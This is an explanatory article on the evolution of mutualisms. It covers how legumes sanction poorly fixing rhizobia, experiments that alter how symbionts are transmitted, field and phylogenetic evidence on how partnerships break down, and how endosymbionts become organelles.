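The experiment measured the penalty for not helping, but not the energy a cheater would save. Oono and colleagues point out that the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps consuming energy when nitrogen gas is absent, and makes hydrogen instead. The soybean rhizobia therefore gained little when they stopped helping, whereas a natural cheater would have spare energy for its own growth. If a sanction halves a cheater's reproduction, it will outreproduce a helper only if withholding nitrogen would otherwise more than double its reproduction.

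### How a plant cuts off a nodule

The likely mechanism in soybeans was a reduced oxygen supply. The plant controls how much gas passes through a barrier in each nodule. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, the barrier let less oxygen through and the nodule's interior held less of it. If the plant had mainly cut the sugar supply, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen would have built up inside the nodule.

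Peas seem to rely more on cutting the carbon supply. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing a significant drop in the carbon reaching penalised nodules. Different legumes may use different methods, or one plant may use several.

In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) compared normal plants of this species, a small relative of alfalfa, with three other groups. One group hosted mutant bacteria that lacked part of the nitrogen-fixing enzyme, another grew in an argon mixture, and the third received a heavy dose of nitrogen fertiliser. In all three, the nodules were much paler than normal because they contained less leghaemoglobin, a red protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. Nodules with the mutant bacteria also had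 fewer infected plant cells.

The protein measurements suggest that the plants did more than reduce supplies to penalised nodules. These nodules contained fewer of the plant proteins that support the symbiosis and more of those involved in defence against disease. The bacteria also shifted towards proteins used for coping with stress and living outside a host. Chen and colleagues argue that such changes probably lower the bacteria's fitness. Proteins are indirect evidence of this, whereas Kiers and colleagues measured it more directly by counting living cells.

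The fertilised plants' nodules also turned pale, even though their bacteria had intact genes for fixing nitrogen. A plant may therefore shut down a nodule because it no longer needs the bacteria's nitrogen, rather than to punish them for failing to supply it. The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020) also describes it as unclear whether plants actively penalise inefficient nodules or just feed the better ones more.

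Underwood and Poole think an even simpler explanation is unlikely, that a busy nodule draws in more carbon merely by consuming it, since fixing nitrogen uses a lot of energy. Under such a rule, a strain that used energy for its own reproduction would receive as much carbon as one that fixed nitrogen, which they judge inconsistent with earlier experiments.

### What a host has to measure

A partner that fixes no nitrogen is easy to detect, so Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues tested how pea plants treat a mediocre one. They used three strains of rhizobia that were genetically identical except in their ability to fix nitrogen. One fixed it at the full rate, one at about 30% of that rate, and one not at all. Each plant received two of the strains in equal amounts, and fluorescent labels showed which strain occupied each nodule.

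The plants' treatment of the 30% strain depended on how well it fixed nitrogen relative to the other strain they hosted. After 28 days, its nodules contained far fewer bacteroids, the swollen cells that fix nitrogen, when the plant also hosted the full-rate strain than when it hosted the non-fixing one. The 30% strain's other bacteria were also smaller, a sign of starvation.

*Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) also found that peas discriminate more when they have a choice of strains. On plants with a single strain, nodules that fixed nitrogen were 21% larger than nodules that didn't. On plants with both strains, fixing nodules were 35% larger than on single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20% smaller, which made the fixing nodules about twice the size of the others.

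A relative standard requires a plant to compare the output of its nodules, and Underwood and Poole tested how small a difference peas can detect. They added a strain that fixed nitrogen at 67% of the full rate. Its nodules were smaller when the plant also hosted the full-rate strain than when the 67% strain was alone, so peas can respond to a shortfall of a third. Peas also penalised a strain that fixed at 43% of the full rate when it shared the plant with the 67% strain, a gap of 24 percentage points. Nobody has shown that peas respond to a shortfall of a tenth or less.

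The plant also tolerates poorer partners when good ones are scarce. Underwood and Poole mixed the full-rate strain and the 43% strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The poorer strain's nodules grew larger as its share of nodules rose, and they approached the size of the full-rate strain's nodules when it occupied nearly all of them. A plant with few good nodules can't get enough nitrogen from them alone, so it has to feed the poor ones. Sanctions may therefore remove cheaters only while they are rare.

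Underwood and Poole measured the size of the five largest nodules of each strain as a proxy for the bacteria's fitness. Counting the bacteria's descendants can give a different result. In the experiments by Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, penalised nodules contained as many reproductive bacteria after 28 days as unpenalised ones, and nodules of the non-fixing strain contained more. The penalty affected these bacteria only later, and in an earlier study of the same strains their numbers had collapsed by day 56. The strength of the sanction therefore depends on how long the bacteria stay in the nodule before they return to the soil.

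### Cheaters that share a nodule

The comparisons above assume that each nodule contains one strain. A nodule can contain two, and a poor strain might then benefit from the nitrogen the other fixes. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues examined 21 pea nodules that contained both the full-rate and the non-fixing strain. The plant treated the two strains alike. Both had similar numbers of bacteroids of similar size, and the plant cells around them deteriorated at the same time.

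Mixed nodules had fewer bacteroids in total than nodules of the full-rate strain and more than nodules of the non-fixing strain, roughly as expected if the plant responds to a nodule's total output. A cheater that shares a nodule with a helpful strain is therefore still penalised, but so is the helpful strain. Inside the mixed nodules, the non-fixing strain also had more reproductive bacteria than the helpful strain. Sanctions on whole nodules favour helpers only if the strains usually occupy separate nodules.

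The anatomy of a pea nodule may make finer discrimination impossible. Pea bacteroids cannot reproduce, so only bacteria that have never fixed nitrogen leave descendants. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* (2017) explains that a plant cannot judge these bacteria by their own performance and can only cut off a nodule in which their relatives, the bacteroids, perform badly. Soybean bacteroids can reproduce, so a soybean could in principle penalise the individual cells that fail to fix nitrogen.

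Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Contrary to the 2026 result, *Managing Friends and Foes* reports sanctions within mixed pea nodules. These sanctions weakened when aphids attacked the plants, although the plants still discriminated between nodules. In studies of other legumes, plant cells containing a poor strain died earlier than their neighbours. But in alfalfa, *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* (2016) found that a non-helpful strain colonised some mixed nodules as efficiently as helpful strains did. Between 27% and 100% of the nodules in those experiments were mixed. If mixed nodules are as common in wild plants, much cheating could go unpunished.

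### When the host can get nitrogen more cheaply

Legumes can also take up nitrate from the soil, which takes less carbon than feeding rhizobia. A host with this alternative might enforce cooperation more strictly, because losing a partner would do it less harm, or less strictly, because the partner no longer matters. Oono and colleagues tested these possibilities in common beans, using a wild strain that is a mediocre partner, plausibly because it stores some of its carbon as PHB, a fat-like reserve that helps it survive and reproduce. A mutant that cannot make PHB fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it respires.

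The researchers divided each bean plant's roots and put one strain on each side. They gave the plants water containing no nitrate, a little, or a lot. After seven weeks without nitrate, nodules of the efficient mutant weighed 4.3 milligrams on average and those of the mediocre wild strain 3.1, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the most nitrate, the averages were lower, at 1.9 and 1.6 milligrams, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

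Nitrate weakened the sanction, as measured by nodule weight. But it also reduced the wild strain's PHB store from 0.17 to 0.08 picograms per cell, so the strain lost much of what it gained by providing less nitrogen. Oono and colleagues could not tell which effect matters more, because nobody knows how many descendants a given amount of PHB yields. A seven-week experiment also cannot show whether rhizobia evolve to fix less nitrogen in fertilised fields.

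Unlike the peas, the beans didn't clearly apply a relative standard. Without nitrate, the mediocre strain's nodules were, if anything, heavier when the plant also had the efficient strain. Oono and colleagues suggest that these beans were too short of nitrogen to be selective. The efficient strain was slow to form nodules, and on plants with both strains and plenty of nitrate, it formed about 3 nodules for every 10 formed by the mediocre strain. This fits the result in peas that a host penalises poor partners less when it has few good ones.

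### Whether the penalised partners were cheaters

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the failure themselves, by removing nitrogen gas or disabling a gene. Such experiments show how a host responds when its partner gives less, but they don't establish that giving less would benefit the partner if the host didn't respond. *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, 2015) defines a partner as a cheater only if giving less raises its fitness relative to its competitors, because without that advantage it won't spread and erode the mutualism.

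Jones and colleagues reviewed evidence from several of the best-studied mutualisms. They found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of these partners met the definition of cheating. This result challenges the common assumption that cheating is widespread and highly damaging. Many poor rhizobia may simply be defective, and Oono and colleagues note that a strain whose own fitness is low will rarely become common enough to threaten the mutualism.

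The soybean experiment is compatible with two explanations for this lack of evidence. Poor partners would have low fitness on normal hosts if sanctions were effective, but also if giving less had never brought an advantage. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to compare a strain that really saves energy with a helpful one, both on plants that impose sanctions and on plants that can't. Underwood and Poole propose searching for pea mutants with defective sanctions to find the genes responsible, and such plants would also make this comparison possible.

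The best evidence so far of an advantage for a non-fixing strain comes from mixed pea nodules, where it had more reproductive bacteria than the strain beside it. Doing better than an immediate competitor meets part of Jones and colleagues' definition, but not all of it, because most nodules contained only one strain and the bacteria were counted before the collapse seen in penalised nodules at day 56.

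Outside legumes, many partners that give nothing back seem to go unpunished. Bronstein, Davidowitz and colleagues (2024) write in *The Hole Truth* that such partners are ubiquitous in nature, but that convincing examples of effective sanctions are relatively few. They studied *Corydalis caseana*, a Colorado wildflower that bumblebees pollinate. Some bees bite a hole near the base of the flower and drink the nectar without touching the pollen. In three summers, the share of flowers with at least one such hole was 22%, 64% and 70%.

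There is little evidence that plants have evolved effective ways to stop these nectar robbers, perhaps because a robbed plant often loses very little. *Corydalis* flowers refill within a day of being emptied. Other studies have found plants that benefit from robbery, and foragers that get more nutrition from pollinating than from robbing. Bronstein and colleagues point out that current theory doesn't predict these findings, because it assumes that cheating always benefits the cheater and always harms its partner. Where either assumption is false, a mutualism may not need sanctions to survive.

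Sanctions therefore look most important in partnerships like that of legumes and rhizobia, where helping uses a lot of energy and several unrelated strains compete on one host. The experiments support the claim that legumes can leave rhizobia worse off when they largely fail to help. They give weaker support to the claim that sanctions have kept rhizobia helpful, because how much rhizobia gain by cheating is still mostly unknown.

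### Changing how symbionts spread

Rhizobia enter each new plant from the soil, so shared reproduction can't keep them helpful to their host. Other experimenters have altered transmission, usually with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The phage f1 suits this purpose because it weakens a bacterium without killing it, so an infected cell can pass the virus to its daughters and also release new viruses that can infect other cells.

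In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice compared two kinds of culture. In the first, such a phage could spread only when infected cells divided, while in the second it could also infect new cells. Less harmful phages prevailed in the first kind and more harmful ones in the second. According to *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, the phages carried genes for antibiotic resistance, so they could benefit a bacterium from the start.

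*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, notes that almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread in other ways. In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) therefore made the phage f1 infect new bacteria at set intervals and, in between, spread only when its hosts divided. These intervals were eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. The phages that had to infect new hosts more often evolved to produce more viruses and do their bacteria more harm. Making host changes less frequent, without preventing them, was enough to make the phage milder.

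Shared transmission can also reduce conflict between two symbionts. Bull and Joel Sachs forced f1 and a related phage, IKe, to infect the same bacteria. At first, each reduced the other's output. After 50 rounds, f1 made 50 times as many copies of itself as at the start, and IKe made 1,000 times as many, according to National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends*. The two had evolved to pack their genes into the same protein coat, so they travelled to the next host together.

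In 2006, Sachs and Wilcox tested how transmission affects mutualism in an animal, the upside-down jellyfish. It houses algae that supply it with sugars, and it normally acquires these algae from seawater. In one treatment, the algae could pass only to the buds from which new jellyfish grow. In the other, they had to leave their host and infect unrelated jellyfish. The algae that had to move evolved to multiply faster and leave in greater numbers, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. The mutualism had thus shifted towards parasitism after a change in transmission alone.

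These experiments all support the prediction that a symbiont becomes less harmful when its future depends on its host's offspring. But wild jellyfish benefit from their algae without vertical transmission, so something else must restrain the algae in nature. Whether a symbiont helps or harms its host can also depend on the surroundings. In the M13 study, infected bacteria multiplied faster than uninfected ones in the small wells of a laboratory plate, even though biologists usually regard the virus as a parasite. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (2023) lists other influences on how harmful a pathogen becomes, including the host's immune response and competition between strains inside the host.

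### Stress and the return to independence

A mutualism can also fail when nobody cheats. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used two strains of *Escherichia coli* that could live only together. One lacked a gene for making the amino acid isoleucine, the other a gene for making methionine, and each leaked the amino acid the other needed. For about 80 generations, the researchers grew 48 mixed populations under each of three conditions: no stress, 3% salt, and the toxic chemical p-nitrophenol. They did the same with the parent strain, which can make both amino acids.

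Without stress, the two partners coexisted to the end. Under salt or p-nitrophenol stress, the mixed populations shrank towards extinction, while the parent strain survived without such a decline. Most of the mixed populations then recovered, 37 of the 48 in salt and 41 of the 48 in p-nitrophenol. In every population that recovered, the strain that needed methionine had died out, and the strain that had needed isoleucine could now grow without a supply of it.

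Genetic sequencing suggests how this happened without the surviving strain regaining its missing gene. In 14 of the 15 salt-stressed populations the researchers sequenced, one of three genes involved in making other amino acids had mutated. One of these genes codes for an enzyme with a weak side reaction that yields the substance the missing gene used to produce. The mutations probably strengthened this reaction. Under p-nitrophenol, 14 of 15 populations had a mutation in a different gene, which may have provided another way to make isoleucine.

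The bacteria seem to have survived mainly by becoming independent, and to have adapted little to the stress itself. Strains that evolved in salt also grew well in p-nitrophenol, and vice versa, although the two substances damage cells in different ways. When the researchers supplied the amino acids from the start, neither strain collapsed on its own as the mixed populations did. It remains uncertain, however, why the partners were more sensitive. In separate growth tests, extra isoleucine did not make the strain that needed it more tolerant of salt.

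Mutual dependence can protect a partnership, but this result shows that it also exposes each partner to the other's failure. While conditions were good, neither strain replaced its partner. Under stress, a mutant that no longer needed its partner had a large advantage, and its success left the other strain without a supplier.

The isoleucine-requiring strain probably survived because of its numbers and its genetics. It outnumbered its partner by 2.5 to 1 before the stress, so it had more chances to produce a useful mutation. It may also have had more genetic routes back to independence. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that if both strains could have regained independence easily, either or both might have survived. Each strain had lost only one gene, and the partnership was an artificial one between members of the same species. A symbiont that has lost hundreds of genes would be much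 less likely to regain its independence.

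## Field studies and family trees: how mutualisms have ended

The partnership between the two *E. coli* strains ended within about 80 generations, under conditions the researchers had chosen. Most wild mutualisms that have ended did so long before anyone could observe them. Biologists reconstruct these endings from the family trees of living species, though in a few places they have studied a partnership in the field as it changed.

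### How a family tree shows a lost partnership

A family tree of species, or phylogeny, shows which species share which ancestors. Biologists usually build it by comparing DNA, then mark which living species have the partner they are studying. Suppose 99 related plants live with root fungi and one does not. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the fungi and one branch lost them. If ten plants without fungi all sit on one branch, an ancestor they share probably lost the fungi, so biologists count one loss. If the ten sit on separate branches among relatives that have fungi, there were probably ten losses. Biologists refine these counts with statistical models that estimate how readily lineages gain and lose a partner, and from that how likely each ancestor was to have had one.

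*Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) cites two breakdowns that biologists found in this way. Some free-living fungi descend from fungi that lived in lichens, and some parasitic moths descend from moths that pollinated their host plants.

In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms describe three ways a mutualism can end: parasitism, abandonment and extinction. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) leaves out extinction and lists switching to a new partner as a separate way.

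Extinction is the hardest pathway to study, because a tree of living species has no branch for a lineage that died out. Suppose 100 plant lineages lost their fungi and 75 of them soon went extinct. The tree would show at most 25 losses, and losing a partner would look much safer than it was. A tree can also miss a loss that a later gain reversed. A study that records only whether a plant has any fungi will also miss cases where a plant stopped associating with one species of fungus but kept others.

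### Plants that lost their root fungi

Werner and colleagues applied the method to arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the ancient type of root fungus that most land plants still have. They collected published records for 3,736 species of seed plants, which include flowering plants and conifers, and placed them on an existing family tree. Their model allowed the partnership to be stable in some branches and easily lost in others. A version with three classes of stability fitted the data best, though one with four fitted almost as well. A version with a single rate for all plants fitted far worse.

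Of the species studied, 2,616 belonged to lineages that strongly tend to keep the fungi, 829 to lineages that readily gain and lose them, and 291 to lineages in which their absence has become entrenched. The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had the fungi, and its descendants have completely lost them about 25 times. That estimate varies across 100 versions of the family tree, with a standard deviation of nearly 8, and includes only losses that persist in surviving lineages.

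The researchers then looked at how the plants without these fungi got their nutrients. Some had switched to another symbiont, such as a different type of root fungus or nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others had evolved ways to get nutrients without a symbiont. Carnivorous plants digest insects, parasitic plants take nutrients from other organisms, and some plants grow cluster roots, dense tufts of fine roots that extract scarce minerals from poor soil. In the sample, 820 species had an alternative symbiont and 109 had one of the other strategies.

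A model that linked losing the fungi to gaining a substitute fitted far better than one that treated the two changes as independent, and it did so on all 100 versions of the family tree. Plants with only the arbuscular fungi or only a substitute tended to stay that way. Plants with both were less stable, perhaps because a plant gains little from maintaining two partners that do the same job. Plants with neither were also unstable. Every lineage in that state had entered it within the past 30 million years, whereas pines switched to another type of fungus more than 200 million years ago.

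Werner and colleagues offer two explanations for the plants with neither the fungi nor a substitute. Lineages that lose their fungi without a substitute may soon die out or regain them. If so, the lack of older examples is indirect evidence of extinctions, which a family tree can't show directly. Alternatively, some of these plants may have partners that nobody has noticed. For example, one member of the cabbage family, which was long thought to lack helpful root fungi, gets phosphate from an unrelated kind of fungus.

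Some plants acquired a substitute for their fungi while they still had them, which probably weakened selection for keeping both. Others lost the fungi first, for example by losing a gene needed for the symbiosis, and survived because a substitute evolved soon afterwards.

The association between losses and substitutes seems robust. Root fungi are easy to misidentify, but the main conclusions held even when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the reports of fungi and a quarter of the reports of their absence were wrong. However, the category of substitutes is broad and includes nitrogen-fixing bacteria, even though arbuscular fungi supply mainly phosphorus and many legumes benefit from having both.

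The study is also weaker evidence about why each partnership ended. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that some plants may have switched because their fungi had become parasitic. Such a plant would look the same on the family tree as one that switched from a helpful fungus to a better source of nutrients. To tell these cases apart, biologists need to observe a partnership while it is changing.

### Clover and 33 years of fertiliser

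Within a single season, fertiliser can substitute for the nutrients a partner supplies. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) pooled results from many studies of partnerships in which one side photosynthesises, including plants with root fungi and algae with corals. Almost everywhere, on land and in the sea, added nutrients benefited the photosynthetic partner at the expense of the other. These changes in performance do not establish that either partner has evolved.

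Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, also looked for evolution. They used a field experiment in Michigan with six pairs of 25-square-metre plots. One plot in each pair had received nitrogen fertiliser since 1989, at the levels farmers use. In July 2022 the researchers took 48 soil cores, half from the fertilised plots. They mixed soil from each core with liquid and added it to pots that each held one clover seedling. The 288 inoculated seedlings received no nitrogen, so they depended on the rhizobia from the soil.

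After eight weeks, seedlings with microbes from the fertilised plots had grown 55% less above ground than those with microbes from the unfertilised plots. Bedwell and colleagues traced the difference to two changes in the soil bacteria.

One change was ecological. The type of *Rhizobium* that dominates clover nodules was about three times rarer, relative to its close relatives, in the fertilised field soil. Seedlings were less likely to form nodules if their soil contained less of it. The genus as a whole had not declined, because fertiliser had favoured other members, many of which rarely live in clover nodules and so do little for clover.

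The evolutionary change affected the genes for symbiosis, which clover rhizobia carry on a plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the chromosome that can pass between bacteria. One version of the plasmid makes the bacteria that carry it poorer partners for clover. This version was more than 28 times as abundant in nodules formed with bacteria from the fertilised plots as in those formed with bacteria from the other plots. The same research group had already found it in bacteria collected from these plots about 15 years earlier, so it was not a temporary fluctuation.

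Bedwell and colleagues conclude that the two changes each accounted for roughly half of the lost growth, but their statistics are less precise than that. Plant growth was 0.44 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the main partner's abundance, and 0.25 standard deviations lower when the poor plasmid dominated the nodules. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't prove they are equal. The plasmid's evolutionary effect also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in this analysis, although a simpler comparison did find that plants with the poor plasmid were smaller.

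The experiment measures how useful the bacteria are to clover that needs them, but clover in the fertilised plots had another source of nitrogen. It also doesn't show why the rhizobia became poorer partners over the 33 years. Plants with plenty of nitrogen may have penalised poor rhizobia less, as common beans did in the laboratory, or the poor plasmid may have spread for some unrelated reason. To show that the rhizobia had become parasites, and not just poorer partners, the researchers would have had to find that clover did worse with them than with no rhizobia at all.

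### Acacias without elephants and giraffes

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa feeds ants with nectar from glands near its leaves and houses them in hollow, swollen thorns. The ants attack animals that browse on the tree. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) examines what happened to this exchange when the browsers disappeared. The study site in Kenya had 12 four-hectare plots, and since 1995 fences had kept all wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms out of six of them.

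Four species of ant compete for the acacias, and one species usually controls each tree. *Crematogaster mimosae*, which held about 52% of the trees, defends them aggressively and depends on their nectar and thorns. *Crematogaster sjostedti*, which held about 16%, is a weaker defender. It makes little use of the nectar, and it nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the stems.

By 2005 the acacias inside the fences were producing fewer swollen thorns and, with most ant species, fewer active nectar glands. The sampled trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, so this was an adjustment by individual trees rather than evolution. *C. mimosae* then became a worse partner. Its workers responded half as aggressively when researchers disturbed a tree, and they were twice as likely to tend scale insects, which suck the tree's sap and give the ants a sugary liquid. The species also lost more than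 30% of its share of the trees, while *C. sjostedti* doubled its share and became the most common ant inside the fences.

This replacement matters because *C. sjostedti* harms its host. In eight years of records on more than 1,750 acacias, the trees it occupied grew more slowly and died twice as often as trees with the other ants. When the researchers removed *C. sjostedti* from some trees, attacks by stem-boring beetles fell by 77% within 18 months compared with trees that kept their colonies. The ant evidently encourages the beetles, whose holes it nests in, while *C. mimosae* seems to keep them away.

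Palmer told Mongabay that without large mammals, "the trees default on their end of the bargain" (*Disappearance of elephants giraffes causes ecological chain reaction*, 2008). The acacias gave the ants less when browsing stopped, but they still needed the ants to protect them from beetles. A partner that withdraws because one benefit has gone can therefore lose another that it still needs.

The evidence is strong for the change in ants and more indirect for the harm to acacias. Palmer and colleagues inferred the harm from the spread of *C. sjostedti* and the higher death rate of the trees it occupies. They found no significant difference between fenced and open plots in the density of trees of the size they sampled, and trees inside the fences also benefited from escaping browsers. The change may be reversible, since in earlier experiments acacias inside the fences had grown shorter ordinary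 spines and researchers could induce them to grow long ones again.

Acacias occupied by *Crematogaster nigriceps*, one of the tree's four ant species, kept producing nectar and the swollen thorns that the ants live in, even inside the fences. This ant prunes its host's shoots, which may affect the tree much as browsing does.

An invasive species can also break up the partnership while the browsers are still there. Riginos, Karande and colleagues (2014), in *Disruption of a protective ant-plant mutualism by an invasive ant*, report that the big-headed ant has invaded parts of the same region of Kenya and that elephants do more damage to acacias as a result. Neither original partner had changed its behaviour first.

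### A parasite that began to help its host

A change in the opposite direction occurred in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* in California. In the 1980s, flies there carried a strain of *Wolbachia*, bacteria that pass from mother to offspring through the egg. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of her eggs fail to hatch. Infected females avoid this loss, so they can leave more offspring than uninfected ones even if they lay fewer eggs. The strain spread more than 700 kilometres north within a decade, although infected females laid 15–20% fewer eggs in the laboratory.

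Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, repeated the egg counts with flies collected in 2002 and 2004. They used an antibiotic to cure some flies from each line and compared them with infected flies from the same line. To make sure the antibiotic did not distort the result, they crossed cured and infected flies from the 2004 collection before counting. Infected females now laid about 10% more eggs than uninfected ones, whereas in the older measurements they had laid an average of 19% fewer. The advantage was clear across the 11 lines together but statistically significant in only three individual lines.

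The researchers still had flies collected in 1988, and infected ones still laid fewer eggs, so a change in laboratory methods could not explain the result. They used repeated crossing to put the old bacteria into flies with the newer genes and the newer bacteria into flies with the old genes. Egg numbers depended on which bacteria a fly carried and showed no effect of the fly's own genes. The bacteria had evolved, probably from the original strain, since flies carrying the old and new bacteria were fully compatible in crosses and the bacteria were identical in the genes the researchers sequenced.

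Such a change would spread because the bacteria are passed on when their hosts reproduce. If infected females with one variant leave 5% more infected daughters than those with another, the ratio of the first variant to the second grows about 17,000-fold over 200 generations, roughly the number between 1988 and 2002. A variant that began as one in 10,000 would then make up about 63% of the bacteria. With a 1% advantage, it would still make up less than one in 1,000. Weeks and colleagues estimate on this basis that the advantage in the wild was around 5%.

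Evidence from wild flies is less certain. In four comparisons from 1988 and 1989, infected females laid on average 8% fewer eggs than uninfected ones, while in five from 1992 and 1993 they laid on average 3% more. The change between the two periods narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Weeks and colleagues had no newer counts from wild females.

Selection had improved the bacteria's effect on the females that transmit them, but the bacteria remained as harmful as before to the offspring of uninfected females that mated with infected males. In laboratory crosses between uninfected females and young infected males, 92% of the eggs died, with no sign of a decline since 1988. An infected female may be better off than her uninfected neighbours even if the species would do as well or better without *Wolbachia*.

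### How often partners turn on each other

Megan Frederickson, a co-author of *Cheaters must prosper*, argued in 2017 that biologists have exaggerated the fragility of mutualism. In *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown*, she accepts that the benefits of an association vary with its surroundings and that experimenters can make partners exchange less. But she distinguishes this variation from evolution into parasitism, and argues that family trees show few mutualists that became parasites.

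Studies of bacteria support her view. Werner and colleagues cite family trees showing that bacterial symbionts rarely stop being mutualists, and that those that do are more likely to become free-living than parasitic. The review she wrote with Jones and colleagues also supports her view, because it found a lack of evidence that partners benefit from cooperating poorly.

Neither field breakdown is a confirmed case of cheating, because a cheater must gain by giving less. *C. sjostedti* harms acacias, but it is a separate species that took over trees from a better partner. The clover rhizobia are closer to cheating, since the poor plasmid became more common and plants whose rhizobia carried it grew less. But Bedwell and colleagues did not show that the plasmid spread because its carriers saved energy by helping less. *Wolbachia* is not an example of a partner turning to cheating either, because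 it began as a parasite and became more helpful.

Frederickson's evidence comes from living species, so it misses lineages that died out. A symbiont that turned on its only host and destroyed it would have left no descendants to count, so turns to parasitism may be rare among survivors even if they were not rare in the past. The moths that stopped pollinating and became parasites show that such a turn can happen and last. But there is no positive evidence that large numbers of mutualisms ended this way, and little support for the claim that they are generally close to doing so.

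Her argument also concerns evolutionary time, over which the partnership between plants and arbuscular fungi has been extremely stable, whereas the acacias' partnership with their ants decayed within ten years. If browsers returned, the exchange might recover, and a family tree would show no sign of the interruption. Both findings can be true, but a low rate of breakdown over 350 million years is a poor guide to what happens in the decade after conditions change.

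The claim that partners turn on each other therefore needs to be distinguished from the claim that a partner leaves once it has a substitute, which has much better evidence. That evidence includes most of the roughly 25 losses of arbuscular fungi, the *E. coli* strain that survived by becoming independent, and a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring a replacement for their essential function. The acacias show that a partner can also give less without having a substitute. Nothing replaced their ants, but the browsing that had stimulated the trees to produce nectar and thorns had stopped.

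One of the two processes can also follow the other. *C. mimosae* turned to sap-sucking insects on trees that had begun to feed it less. Someone who saw only the ants and the sap-suckers might have concluded that the ants had ended a fair exchange, although the acacias had changed first.

Even when a partner does well after leaving a mutualism, the one it leaves may suffer. Werner and colleagues followed only the plants, so their results do not show what happened to the fungi, most of which could still live with many other plants. *C. mimosae*, by contrast, nests only in the acacias' swollen thorns. Its colonies inside the fences were on average 47% smaller than those outside.

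## How an endosymbiont becomes part of its host

A partner that lives inside another organism can lose the ability to leave. This happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria and chloroplasts more than 1.5 billion years ago. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, report that the DNA left in a mitochondrion codes for at most 66 proteins. Plastids, the organelle family that includes chloroplasts, have genes for at most 240. *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living relative of mitochondria, has genes for about 3,700 proteins, and *Synechocystis*, a free-living relative of chloroplasts, has about 3,200.

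To become an organelle, an endosymbiont has to enter its host, survive there and reach the host's offspring. It then loses genes that the host makes redundant, and some of its other genes may move to the host's nucleus. Proteins made by the host begin to enter it, and the host starts to control when it divides. The order can vary, and some endosymbionts have completed only a few of these steps in 100 million years. The early steps are easy to reverse, but the later ones are nearly irreversible for the symbiont, even though its host can sometimes still lose or replace it.

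### Entering a host and surviving there

Some hosts swallow their future symbionts, as *Paramecium* does with its algae. Other symbionts break into their hosts, such as the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which enters certain strains of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* by releasing enzymes that break down the fungus's cell wall.

Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, bypassed this step to study what happens next. They pushed a hollow probe into young fungal threads and injected up to about 30 bacteria at a time through an opening less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. In six injections they used *Escherichia coli*, which does not normally live in fungi. The bacteria multiplied quickly and formed dense clumps, and the fungus built internal walls around them. Some of the sealed compartments burst, but the rest of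 the fungus grew normally. The researchers found no *E. coli* in the spores, the cells from which new fungi grow, although their method could detect one infected spore in a million.

They then injected *M. rhizoxinica* into a strain of the fungus that has no natural endosymbionts. These bacteria spread through the threads without causing walls to form, and a few reached the spores. *M. rhizoxinica* was already adapted to life in a closely related host, so the experiment is more direct evidence of how an endosymbiont can change hosts than of how a free-living bacterium becomes an endosymbiont.

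A host can undo these first steps by killing, expelling or walling off the symbiont. The symbiont can also leave if it has kept what it needs to live outside the host.

### Reaching the host's offspring

At first, the implanted *M. rhizoxinica* greatly reduced the fungus's reproduction. Only 6.3% of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63% of spores without them. Giger and colleagues used a sorting machine to pick out the spores with bacteria, grew new fungi from them and repeated the process. After ten rounds, 75% of the spores with bacteria germinated, about the same as spores without them. The share of all spores that both carried bacteria and germinated rose from 0.0006% to an average of 14%.

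The adaptation seems to have occurred in the fungus. The researchers detected no new mutations in the bacteria, but nine mutations had each become common in at least one fungal population. When they injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88% of the resulting spores that contained bacteria germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair. The evolved spores also carried fewer bacteria. The sequencing could have missed large DNA rearrangements, so it does not completely rule out changes in the bacteria.

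Transmission was still reversible. Without the sorting machine, bacteria-free spores outcompeted those with the original pairing, which fell below one in 100,000 within a single round. The evolved pairing took four or five rounds to fall that far. The fungus's natural partnership with *M. rhizoxinica* is much harder to end, because the host strains cannot reproduce through spores without their bacteria.

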